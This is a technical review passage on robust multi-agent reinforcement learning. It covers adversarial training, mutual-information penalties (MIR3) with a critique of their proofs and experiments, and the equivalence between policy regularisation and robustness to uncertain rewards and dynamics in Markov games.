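The robust version, Adv-PPO, penalises the KL divergence between the policy's output on the true observation and on the worst nearby one, and adds a less computationally demanding penalty for random nearby observations. It also trains partly on attacked observations. Early versions computed these attacks from the policy as it learned, and the policy soon stopped exploring. Ahmed addresses this instability with a cruder method than the Stackelberg gradient, using a frozen copy of the baseline to generate the attacks. The worst-case penalty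 stays off at first and then grows, so that the robots learn the task before they learn to be cautious. Ahmed keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack instead of the one with the highest nominal performance.

A further step, MACER, adds random noise to each observation and penalises the policy if it prefers its chosen action by too small a margin. The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals across 21 attack settings.

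| Training | No attack | Mean under attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER applied afterwards | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

The last row shows why smoothness should not be a goal in itself. Ahmed trained a new policy to imitate the finished one, and smoothed the new policy during that training. It was the smoothest policy by the study's own measure, but it failed even without an attack because it reached situations that the finished policy had never encountered.

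The two successful versions seem to lose very little nominal performance, but the experiment could hardly have detected a small loss. With 30 episodes of four robots, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to about one more or one fewer robot reaching its goal. Only the MACER step has more than one training seed.

The worst-case figures also depend on the attack. The 2.5% comes from a single-step gradient attack. A more thorough attack of the same size, with ten steps and five restarts, left plain PPO with 72.5% and the MACER version with 82.5%, a much smaller gain. Both attacks search for a perturbation that changes the robot's action, yet the more thorough one did far less damage. A perturbation that changes an action does not necessarily hurt the team, and a smoothness penalty controls only the change in action.

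Ahmed does not compare the method with ERNIE, and did not test larger maps or teams.

In most of this work, the penalty strength $\lambda$ is set by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead adjust it during training, raising it when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerated share of the return and lowering it otherwise. They tested single simulated robots against 2,328 trained attackers per method and task. On one task, the adjustable penalty raised the worst attacked return from 3,796 to 4,802 without reducing nominal performance. On another, it raised the worst attacked return from 401 to 3,866 but lowered the nominal return from 6,129 to 5,763. On the third, the nominal return fell from 3,555 to 2,276 and robustness did not improve.

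## Penalising how much actions depend on past observations

Smoothness penalties deal only with small changes in what an agent observes. But when a teammate breaks down or an intruder takes control of it, the other agents observe a large, real change, such as a robot driving the wrong way. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, whose journal version appeared in October 2025, therefore penalises reactions to changes of any size. Its method, MIR3, lowers the reward according to how much each agent's actions depend on its history. The agents train only in ordinary conditions, without an adversary.

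### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$I(h;a) = H(a) - H(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p\big)\big]$$

The entropy $H(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ measures uncertainty about the action when only its overall distribution $p(a)$ is known. $H(a \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the history is also known. The difference $H(a) - H(a \mid h)$ equals the average, over histories, of the KL divergence from the agent's action distribution after a particular history, $p(a \mid h)$, to its overall distribution $p(a)$.

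Suppose a robot can go left or right, and its history contains only the direction its teammate took, which was left half the time.

| Policy | Chance of going left after teammate went left | Chance of going left after teammate went right | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Usually follows | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Leans towards following | 60% | 40% | 0.02 |
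| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The robot that flips a coin and the robot that always goes left both have zero mutual information because neither depends on its teammate, even though the first is unpredictable and the second is perfectly predictable.

### How MIR3 trains

MIR3 replaces the team's reward at each step with

$$r_t^{MI} = r_t - \lambda \sum_i \hat I(h_t^i; a_t^i)$$

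and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm alone. It can therefore be added to MADDPG, QMIX or MAPPO. After each episode, the algorithm stores the histories and actions, updates an estimator of mutual information, subtracts the penalty from the rewards, and updates the value functions and policies as usual.

An exact calculation would need the full distribution of histories. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, provide the estimate that MIR3 uses instead:

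$$I_{CLUB}(h;a) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h,a)}[\log p(a \mid h)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(h)}\mathbb{E}_{p(a)}[\log p(a \mid h)]$$

The first term measures how well a history predicts the action that followed it. The second measures how well the same history predicts an action from an unrelated moment. If actions do not depend on history, the two terms are equal. Otherwise their difference is larger than the true mutual information, so keeping the difference small also limits the mutual information.

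The bound can be far above the true value. For the robot that follows its teammate 90% of the time, the bound is 0.88 and the true value is 0.37. For the robot that always follows, the bound is infinite, because the second term contains the logarithm of zero. In practice a neural network has to learn $p(a \mid h)$ from samples, and the resulting estimate may fall below the true value. Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate is still an upper bound if the network's joint distribution of histories and actions is closer to the true one than to one in which histories and actions are independent. Otherwise, the estimate is off by less than the network's error, measured as a KL divergence.

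MIR3's theory concerns the mutual information between the team's joint history and joint action, whereas its algorithm adds up separate estimates for each agent. The sum is never smaller than the joint value, because each agent draws its action independently given its own history, but it penalises coordination more heavily. If five agents all choose left or right according to one shared signal, the joint mutual information is 0.69 nats and the sum is 3.47 nats.

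To save computation in large teams, the journal version proposes replacing the histories with the global state, so that one estimate covers everyone. This substitute can understate how much the agents depend on their histories, although the journal version describes it as still an upper bound, on the grounds that the state contains more information than the histories. Agents choose actions from their histories, so the state can be related to their actions only through those histories. The data-processing inequality, which *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) sets out alongside the other standard definitions, implies that the state cannot contain more information about the actions than the histories do, so $I(s;a) \le I(h;a)$.

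### The proof and its assumptions

The theoretical argument for MIR3 starts from an objective that most people would accept. Let $\phi$ be a set of compromised agents and $\pi_\alpha$ the policy that an attacker gives them. The defenders want to maximise

$$V_\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_\phi\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\phi)\Big]$$

which is nominal performance plus worst-case performance, averaged over the possible sets of compromised agents.

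The proof recasts this objective using control as inference, a framework that turns rewards into probabilities. It assigns each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, then looks for the policy whose trajectories match that distribution most closely. The effect is to add an entropy bonus to the reward:

$$J^0(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tau^0}\big[r_t + H(a_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

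where $\tau^0$ is a trajectory without an attack. A matching term $J^\phi$ covers trajectories in which the agents in $\phi$ are compromised, and the full objective is $J(\pi) = J^0(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\phi[\min_{\pi_\alpha} J^\phi(\pi)]$.

The paper uses importance sampling to connect $J^\phi$ to training without attacks. Each recorded action is weighted by its probability under the attacked policy divided by its probability under the original one, so an action twice as likely under attack counts double. The paper calls the resulting estimate unbiased, but it is biased because the stated weights correct only the current action and ignore how earlier attacks would have changed the history. This error has little effect, since neither the rest of the proof nor the algorithm uses the weights.

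The main result is then

$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tau^0}\big[r_t - \lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big]$$

Because the attacker's objective is the opposite of the defenders', the proof writes the logarithm of the attacker's policy as a constant minus the logarithm of the defenders' policy. It then drops the reward earned under attack and bounds the remaining attack terms by $-H(a_t)$. Adding the $H(a_t \mid h_t)$ from $J^0$ gives $-I(h_t;a_t)$.

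The argument relies on several assumptions, some of them unstated:

- Attacks make all histories equally likely when averaged over the sets of compromised agents. The paper calls this uniform coverage.
- Attacker and defenders both follow the optimal entropy-regularised policies for the same Q-function, and the constant linking those policies can be ignored. In fact it varies with the history.
- Rewards are never negative. Otherwise dropping the reward under attack could raise the expression instead of lowering it.
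- Histories have the same distribution with and without an attack. The last step subtracts an entropy under attack from one without an attack, and the difference is mutual information only if the two distributions match.

A 2024 preprint of the paper says that the assumption of uniform coverage may not hold and that the bound "can be loose in some circumstances". The journal version also says the assumption may not hold, and adds that its own tests with one or two attackers violate it but that MIR3 still did well in them.

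The trouble is worse than looseness. Suppose that rewards are never negative and there are finitely many actions, so that entropies are never negative either. Then every $J^\phi$ is at least zero, $J^0$ is at least the expected reward, and it follows immediately that

$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tau^0}[r_t]$$

This bound has no penalty, and it is at least as tight as MIR3's because mutual information cannot be negative. By the paper's own standard, ordinary training would therefore be the better way to maximise robustness. If rewards can be negative, MIR3's bound can also be false. For example, a team that always performs the same fixed actions might earn 10 in normal conditions and −100 under attack. Its entropy and mutual information are both zero, so $J = -90$, which is below MIR3's lower bound of 10.

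So the theorem gives no reason to prefer a policy with low mutual information. A more informative result would have to include the size of the disturbance, as a bound in *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2021) does. They limit how much a single robot's controller can depend on its estimate of the state, then bound the controller's cost under a faulty estimator in terms of that limit, the size of the errors and the cost with perfect estimates.

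### Two informal arguments for the penalty

MIR3 can be interpreted as an information bottleneck. The standard information bottleneck compresses an input $X$ into a representation $Z$ that still predicts a target $Y$, by minimising $\beta I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$. In MIR3, the history is the input, the action is the representation, and reward replaces the target. Agents should therefore use information from the history only when it increases reward enough to outweigh the penalty. For example, a robot may have learned to wait for a partner that always arrived in training. The penalty removes this habit if waiting brings little extra reward.

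However, the penalty does not distinguish unreliable correlations from useful ones. It applies equally to each unit of information an agent uses, whether the agent is watching a teammate or an enemy. It also averages over the histories that occur in training, so reactions to rare events add very little to it. An agent that abandons its post only when a teammate stalls, in one history out of a thousand, has a mutual information of about 0.008. Yet a faulty teammate produces such histories, and MIR3 can protect against them only if agents that rely less on their teammates in ordinary conditions also do so in unfamiliar ones.

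In the other argument, $p(a)$ is a learned action prior, a default from which the agent departs only when the reward justifies it. Maximum-entropy training is the special case in which the prior is uniform. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) had already used a learned prior for single agents, and its method beat a leading maximum-entropy method at controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In StarCraft, advancing and attacking are usually good moves whatever has happened so far. MIR3 makes them the default, so a confused agent should at least keep fighting. How safe this is depends on the task, because an action that is common in training may be terrible when something goes wrong.

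Other researchers have increased the dependence between teammates instead of penalising it. Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, let each agent's policy depend on its neighbours' policies, which raises a lower bound on the mutual information between them. Their teams learned from fewer samples and earned higher rewards in several cooperative tasks. The journal version of the MIR3 paper replies that tighter coordination can make failures spread further. Both claims can be true, in which case removing the dependence should reduce nominal performance in tasks that need close coordination.

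### StarCraft, drones and real robots

The main tests added MIR3 to both MADDPG and QMIX on six StarCraft tasks. For each trained team, the researchers froze the policies and trained a new adversary to control one agent and minimise the team's reward. They repeated this for every agent in the team and for five training seeds. The original maps were unwinnable with one agent under the adversary's control, so the researchers gave the team extra units, for example four marines against three.

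MIR3 withstood these adversaries better than every baseline on all six tasks, with both algorithms. The baselines were ERNIE and ROM-Q, plus M3DDPG and ROMAX where the algorithm allowed them. According to the preprint, the baselines did well against the adversaries they had trained against but failed against the new ones. MIR3 also did best when there were two traitors, for example on a map with five marines against three.

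Recordings suggest why the other methods did worse. Plain MADDPG agents followed the traitor forward without shooting and died. Agents from the robust baselines were harder to mislead but no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, which MIR3 agents mostly kept doing. With nine marines against eight, all methods did worse. MIR3's MADDPG agents sometimes failed to pick the same target, and its QMIX agents still drifted back and forth with the traitor, though less than the others.

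The paper reports no loss of nominal performance in any of these tasks. But the extra units also let the team outnumber its enemies in unattacked battles. This makes those battles easier, so a small loss of skill could easily go unnoticed there.

MIR3 also protected against ordinary faults. On two maps, the researchers added Gaussian noise to all observations, made agents repeat their previous action 30% of the time, or raised the skill of the built-in opponent. MIR3 performed better under these conditions than plain MADDPG and the max-min methods. In simulated drone swarms trained with MAPPO, it outperformed ERNIE, ROM-Q and EIR, in which agents infer which teammates are unreliable.

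In the last test, ten small wheeled robots had to gather in one place while one of them followed an adversarial policy. In simulation, plain MADDPG agents clustered tightly and waited for the adversary, which did not join them. MIR3 agents chased it, although they had never met an adversary in training. The researchers then transferred the policies directly to real robots in an arena two metres square and ran each method ten times. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best baseline. The real MIR3 robots did not chase the adversary, but they gathered without following it. The adversary drew away at least one robot under each robust baseline, and plain MADDPG failed completely.

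MIR3 trains quickly because it does not need to compute attacks. The table shows seconds per training epoch. The StarCraft figures are from the map with four marines against three.

| Training | StarCraft, MADDPG | StarCraft, QMIX | Robots gathering, MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | – | 2.16 |
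| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | – | 2.82 |

The overhead is 11%, 17% and 3% in these three settings, but 55% for MADDPG with nine marines against eight. The journal version describes even this overhead as moderate.

The preprint notes that max-min training may work better than MIR3 when a task has only one or a few threat scenarios, because it can prepare for each of them thoroughly. For example, an operator who knows that only one particular robot is exposed to attack can train against that. This limitation of MIR3 is useful to know, although the journal version's conclusion leaves it out.

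### How strong the penalty can be

The researchers tested MADDPG with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on the map with four marines against three. Increasing $\lambda$ up to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ improved robustness, while nominal performance held steady or rose slightly. Above that value, both collapsed.

A strong enough penalty drives the mutual information between past observations and actions to zero, so the policy ignores everything it sees. Its agents may still choose some actions more often than others, but they cannot aim at an enemy because it is nearby or retreat because they are hurt. A traitor cannot mislead such a team, but the team loses with or without one.

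If the robot that can follow its teammate left or right earns a reward of 1 for following and nothing for going the other way, the best policy under the exact penalty follows with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\lambda})$. For a single choice, performance declines gradually as $\lambda$ grows, from 99.3% correct at $\lambda = 0.2$ to 73% at $\lambda = 1$ and 55% at $\lambda = 5$. But if winning took 30 correct choices in a row, a robot that got each one right 99.3% of the time would win about 82% of its games, and one at 73% would almost never win.

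The paper attributes the slight rise in nominal performance at small $\lambda$ to the information bottleneck, which has improved accuracy in computer vision. Another possible explanation is that plain MADDPG was performing below its potential, as COMA evidently was in the ERNIE experiments.

The threshold of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ is specific to this task. Multiplying all rewards by ten would require a $\lambda$ ten times as large for the same effect. The preprint used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for MADDPG in StarCraft, $10^{-4}$ for QMIX and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the gathering robots. The MADDPG value is the highest tested before the collapse, which leaves little room for error. A $\lambda$ that is far too large is easy to spot, because the team fails even when nobody attacks it.

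The choice of estimator seems to matter less. On two StarCraft maps, CLUB gave the best robustness, but three alternatives came reasonably close.

### Penalising or hiding only some of the information

A narrower penalty could leave agents free to react to their own circumstances. In *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration*, Wang, Ye and Lu split what an agent knows into information about itself, $s_i^+$, and information that varies with the team's make-up, $s_i^-$. They penalise only $I(a_i; s_i^- \mid s_i^+)$, which measures how much the agent's action depends on $s_i^-$ once $s_i^+$ is known. The method was meant to prepare agents for unfamiliar combinations of teammates, not for traitors. In StarCraft, it matched the baselines on the team compositions used in training and did better on new ones.

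Wang and colleagues also identify a difficulty that applies to MIR3. The penalty compares the policy with its own average behaviour, which changes whenever the policy does. They prove that learning converges to an optimal policy if that average stays fixed, and then use an approximation for the case where it changes. The MIR3 paper also proves convergence, but its proof holds both the policy and the penalty fixed. The proof therefore shows that the algorithm can correctly evaluate a given policy, but not that it finds the best one.

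Lee and colleagues instead use mutual information to decide what to hide from their teams during training. They split a team into two groups and hide the parts of each agent's observation that depend most on the other group's actions. They also sometimes replace an agent's action with the one that has the least mutual information with the other group's actions. In a battle with eight marines, one of them disabled, teams trained this way won 88.4% of the time. The win rate fell to 78.1% when random noise was added to the same parts of the observation instead of hiding them.

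Agents trained with missing information can learn to manage without it and still use it when it is available, whereas MIR3 penalises them for using it at all. The approach of Lee and colleagues should therefore do better on tasks that reward close coordination, though it brings an adversary back into training. Their baselines did not include MIR3, so nobody has yet tested this prediction directly.

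## When a regularised game is the same as a robust game

For some penalties simpler than those in ERNIE and MIR3, researchers have found exactly which set of disturbances the penalised policy is the best choice for. These penalties depend only on the probabilities an agent gives its actions in each state. An agent that maximises its return minus such a penalty also maximises its worst-case return over a particular uncertainty set of rewards. The theory behind ERNIE and MIR3 does not identify such a set.

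### One agent with uncertain rewards

A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process (MDP). Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved the equivalence for this case.

Suppose the agent chooses among its actions in some state with probabilities $\pi$, written as a vector. The nominal rewards are $r^\star$, and an adversary may add any change $x$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$. The agent's worst expected reward is

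$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{R}} \langle r^\star + x, \pi\rangle = \langle r^\star, \pi\rangle - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}}(-\pi), \qquad \sigma_{\mathcal{R}}(y) = \max_{x\in\mathcal{R}} \langle x, y\rangle$$

The support function $\sigma_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures how far the set $\mathcal{R}$ extends in a given direction. The term $\sigma_{\mathcal{R}}(-\pi)$ penalises the policy, and the shape of $\mathcal{R}$ determines the form of the penalty. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the ball of all changes whose 2-norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most $\rho$, the penalty is $\rho\|\pi\|_2$.

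This norm is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for one that mixes evenly over $n$ actions. Mixing helps because the adversary has one budget across all actions, and lowering an action's reward hurts the agent only when the agent takes that action.

The equivalence removes the need to simulate an adversary. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of the earlier paper, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) derive a gradient for the robust objective that uses only experience from the nominal environment.

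Other work reached similar conclusions for other penalties. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) also used convex duality. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studied maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward.

### Several players

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, extended the equivalence to games. The simplest case is a matrix game, in which all players act once and then receive their payoffs. Player $i$'s payoffs form a matrix $r_i^\star$ with one row for each of its own actions and one column for each combination of the others' actions. If the true matrix is $r_i^\star + R$ for some $R$ in $\mathcal{R}_i$, then

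$$\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_i} \pi_i^\top (r_i^\star + R)\,\pi_{-i} = \pi_i^\top r_i^\star \pi_{-i} - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_i}\big(-\pi_i \pi_{-i}^\top\big)$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ holds the probabilities of the others' combined actions. The worst-case payoff is again the nominal payoff minus a support function, which now depends on everyone's policy.

In a robust equilibrium, no player can raise its worst-case payoff by changing only its own policy. The equation holds for every choice of policies, so a player's best response is the same in the robust game and the regularised game, and the two games have the same equilibria. The adversary here changes only the payoffs. The other players pursue their own interests, whereas M3DDPG treats them as hostile.

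If $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the ball of matrices whose squared entries sum to at most $\rho^2$, the penalty is $\rho\,\|\pi_i\|_2\,\|\pi_{-i}\|_2$, so its coefficient $\lambda$ equals the ball's radius. McMahan and colleagues define the ball by how much a matrix can stretch a vector, which admits more matrices but gives the same penalty. For norms other than the 2-norm, their printed theorem pairs penalties with the wrong balls. According to the lemma in their proof, the penalty $\lambda\|\pi_i\|_p\|\pi_{-i}\|_q$ corresponds to the ball of matrices that turn any vector of $q$-norm 1 into one of $p^*$-norm at most $\lambda$, where $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$.

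### A worked example

Suppose the opponent has two actions and plays each half the time. Against this mixture, a player's two actions are worth 1.5 and 1. The penalty is the product of the two players' 2-norms with coefficient 1, and the opponent's norm is $1/\sqrt2$. If the player takes the better action with probability $p$, its worst-case payoff is

$$1.5p + (1-p) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

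This is highest at $p \approx 0.79$. The robust player then earns 1.394 in the nominal game, 0.106 less than the 1.5 it would earn by always taking the better action. Its worst-case payoff is 0.024 higher, at 0.817 instead of 0.793.

The adversary's best attack on the robust player lowers the value of the better action by 0.683 and the value of the other by 0.183. Both are then worth 0.817, so the player could not have done better by changing its probabilities. Against a player who always takes the better action, the adversary uses its whole budget on that action and lowers its value to 0.793. The other action is then worth more, but the player never takes it.

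The next table repeats the calculation for other coefficients.

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Probability of better action | Nominal payoff | Worst case, robust player | Worst case, always taking better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.146 | 1.146 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.394 | 0.817 | 0.793 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.315 | 0.282 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.281 | −0.734 | −1.328 |

Below $\lambda \approx 0.71$, the penalty does not change the player's behaviour, so it affects neither nominal nor worst-case performance. Above that, the loss in nominal performance grows slowly and never exceeds 0.25, the loss from mixing evenly, while the gain in the worst case keeps growing.

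The robust player's policy also depends on how the opponent behaves. If the opponent always played one action and the player's two actions were still worth 1.5 and 1, the opponent's norm would be 1. The adversary could then concentrate on a single column of the matrix, and at $\lambda = 1$ the robust player would take the better action only 69% of the time.

### How much protection entropy describes

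Entropy regularisation is far more common in practice than norm penalties. It adds $\lambda H(\pi_i)$ to the payoff, where $H$ is the entropy of the player's actions. Derman and colleagues worked out a matching set, in which the reward for each action $a$ changes by at least

$$\lambda \log\frac{1}{\pi_i(a)}$$

with no upper limit. The adversary picks the smallest change allowed, and averaging it over the player's actions gives exactly $\lambda H(\pi_i)$. But a probability is never more than 1, so this change is never negative. The adversary in this set cannot lower any reward.

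In the worked example, a player with an entropy bonus of $\lambda = 1$ takes the better action 62% of the time. The least favourable rewards in the matching set make both actions worth 1.974, which is more than the 1.5 the player could earn at most in the nominal game. The equivalence is therefore exact but offers no protection against lower rewards.

McMahan and colleagues give the same kind of set for games, but a sign error hides the problem. Their printed interval starts at $\lambda\log\pi_i(a)$, which would allow reductions and correspond to a penalty on randomness instead of a bonus. Their proof requires the interval to start at $-\lambda\log\pi_i(a)$.

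The difficulty is that the set depends on the policy. If this is allowed, every penalty is equivalent to some form of robustness. For a penalty $\Omega(\pi)$, one can define the set for policy $\pi$ to contain a single change, which lowers every payoff by $\Omega(\pi)$. Such an equivalence is informative only if the set describes disturbances that could happen.

The KL divergence from a uniform policy over $n$ actions differs from negative entropy only by the constant $\log n$, so using it as the penalty gives the same best policy. Its matching set is more useful because it allows reductions in value, of up to $\lambda\log(n\pi_i(a))$, for actions that the player takes more often than the uniform policy would. In the example, the better action's value falls by 0.219 and the other's rises by 0.281, so both are worth 1.281.

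This second set also has a version that does not depend on the policy. The adversary may reduce the reward for each action by any $\Delta(a)$, negative values being increases, as long as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1$$

Eysenbach and Levine use a set of this form in an example with two actions. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) also describes how such an adversary must offset reward reductions with increases in each state. With two actions and $\lambda = 1$, it must raise one reward by 1.05 to lower the other by 0.5. It can never lower a reward by more than 0.69, however much it raises the other. Entropy thus protects a player against misjudging which action is better. The set excludes cases where one action gets worse and nothing else improves. Shifting the whole set down by a constant would include such cases without changing the best policy, but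 it would lower the guaranteed payoff by the same constant.

The table summarises the matches for a player in a matrix game.

| Penalty | Matching changes to the payoffs | Does the set depend on the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda\|\pi_i\|_2\|\pi_{-i}\|_2$ | Any matrix of size at most $\lambda$ | No |
| Negative entropy, $-\lambda H(\pi_i)$ | Increases of at least $\lambda\log(1/\pi_i(a))$ | Yes |
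| KL divergence from uniform | Reductions of up to $\lambda\log(n\pi_i(a))$ for frequent actions, increases for rare ones | Yes, but a fixed version exists |

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse. For any collection of possible reward functions, there is some reward function for which maximum-entropy training finds a policy with the best worst-case reward. That function is $\log\pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the same policy, so finding it still requires solving the robust problem, which limits the result's usefulness.

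Training with entropy has helped single agents cope with changed surroundings in experiments. Eysenbach and Levine trained two simulated robots, one with entropy and one without, to insert a peg into a hole, and then searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the robot trained with entropy succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the goal. Neither succeeded when the hole moved further. In a task where the robot pushes a puck, policies trained with different entropy coefficients all did well when undisturbed, but only the one with the largest coefficient withstood larger pushes to the puck.

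The theory only partly explains these results because the experiments changed the environment, not the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine offer a theorem for changed dynamics, but it requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward, and they state that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. The printed bound also fails in simple cases. For a single step with a reward of 1, two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states, the bound guarantees at least 4 with the set size given in the paper, but the reward plus entropy is only 1.69 even without a disturbance.

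### Markov games and rectangularity

In a Markov game, the players face a matrix game in every state. McMahan and colleagues consider games that last a fixed number of steps $H$. If only the rewards are uncertain, player $i$'s worst-case value at step $h$ is

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^\star_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + V_{i,h+1}(s')\big] - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_{i,s,h}}\big(-\pi_{i,h}(s)\,\pi_{-i,h}(s)^\top\big)$$

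One can solve such a game backwards from the last step, where each state is a matrix game with a penalty. The equilibria at each step give the values needed to solve the step before.

The equation holds for every set of policies, not just equilibria. So if the set of reward changes is fixed in advance, anyone can estimate a trained policy's worst-case return without an adversary, by running the policy in the nominal environment and subtracting the penalty in each state it visits.

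All of this depends on an assumption called rectangularity, under which the adversary chooses separately in each state. In the stricter $(s,a)$-rectangular version, it also chooses separately for each joint action. The calculation can then proceed state by state, because the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. Derman and colleagues note that without some such structure, even the single-agent robust problem can be NP-hard.

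The rectangularity assumption makes the adversary stronger than many real disturbances. A robot may carry an unknown load, but the load weighs the same wherever the robot goes. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose whichever weight is worst in each state. A policy trained against this set may be more cautious than the real uncertainty justifies.

Under the stricter version, the player also has no reason to mix. If each action in the worked example could lose up to $\rho$ independently, the two actions would be worth $1.5-\rho$ and $1-\rho$ in the worst case, so the player should always take the first. Mixing helps when the adversary has to divide a budget among the actions.

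### Uncertain transitions

When the dynamics are uncertain, the harm from a disturbance depends on how much the possible next states are worth. The penalty must therefore involve future value as well as the policy. For a ball of radius $\rho$ around the nominal transition probabilities, with 2-norms, the worst-case value becomes

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^\star_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + V_{i,h+1}(s')\big] - \rho\,\|V_{i,h+1}\|_2\,\|\pi_h(s)\|_2$$

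where $\|V_{i,h+1}\|_2$ is the norm of the list of values of all states at the next step, and $\pi_h(s)$ is the joint policy. Derman and colleagues call the single-agent version a twice regularised MDP, because it penalises both the policy and the value.

The formula makes robust evaluation much faster. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues computed the worst-case value of a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty. Solving a minimisation problem at every step gave the same values but took 54.8 seconds.

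However, the ball contains impossible environments, because the altered transition probabilities can be negative and need not add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible next states, the players do not randomise, and $\rho = 0.1$. If the next states are worth 10 and 0, the penalty is 1. If both are worth 10, the penalty rises to 1.41, even though no valid change in the probabilities could alter the expected value of the next state.

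A set limited to valid probability distributions avoids this. If the adversary may move at most 10% of the probability from one next state to another, the greatest loss is 1 when the states' values are 10 and 0, and zero when the values are equal. McMahan and colleagues also cover such sets, but their printed formula for this example subtracts a quantity from itself, so the penalty is always zero. Learning algorithms for uncertain dynamics mostly use valid distributions too.

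In games without a fixed length, the norm penalty also works only for very small balls. The results of Derman and colleagues require

$$\rho < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 25 states, the radius must be below 0.022. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10,000 states, it must be below about 0.0001. Other norms can remove the dependence on the number of states.

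A second, even more restrictive condition forces the radius to zero if any action makes any next state impossible. This happens in almost every physical space, since a robot cannot jump across a room, for example. Without the condition, raising the value of an unreachable state would increase $\|V\|_2$, and with it the penalty, which could lower the agent's worst-case value.

### Why robust zero-sum games are hard

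In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. McMahan and colleagues proved that when the payoffs of such a game are uncertain, finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, a problem that computer scientists believe has no polynomial-time algorithm. The result holds even with a single state, a single step and $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty.

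Each player prepares for a different worst case. Suppose a joint action nominally gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 a reward of −1, and each reward may change by up to 2. Player 1 then prepares for a reward of −1 and player 2 for a reward of −3. These add up to −4 rather than zero, so neither player's loss is the other's gain.

The proof turns any two-player game into a robust zero-sum game. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two players' payoff matrices, lowered by a constant if necessary so that no entry is positive. The nominal payoff matrix is $(A-B)/2$ for player 1 and its negative for player 2. Each payoff may change by up to $-(A+B)/2$ in either direction, so the worst-case matrix is $A$ for player 1 and $B$ for player 2. A fast algorithm for robust zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player game. Uncertain transitions cause the same difficulty with just two states and two steps.

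Some uncertainty sets avoid the problem. McMahan and colleagues call a set player-decomposable if its support function splits into a sum:

$$\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_i}(-\pi_i\pi_{-i}^\top) = \Omega_{i,i}(\pi_i) + \Omega_{i,-i}(\pi_{-i})$$

A player cannot influence the part that depends on its opponent, so that part does not affect its choice. Removing it leaves a zero-sum game in which each player has a penalty on its own policy. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for such games if the penalties are strongly convex and easy to compute.

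The product of norms in the worked example does not split like this, but a related uncertainty set gives a penalty that does. If the adversary can change each column of the payoff matrix separately, by up to $\rho$ in 2-norm, the penalty is $\rho\|\pi_i\|_2$ whatever the opponent does. This adversary is stronger. At $\rho = 1$, the player in the example takes the better action 69% of the time, and its worst-case payoff falls from 0.817 to 0.589. McMahan and colleagues intend a set of this kind, but the norm they print still includes a factor that depends on the opponent.

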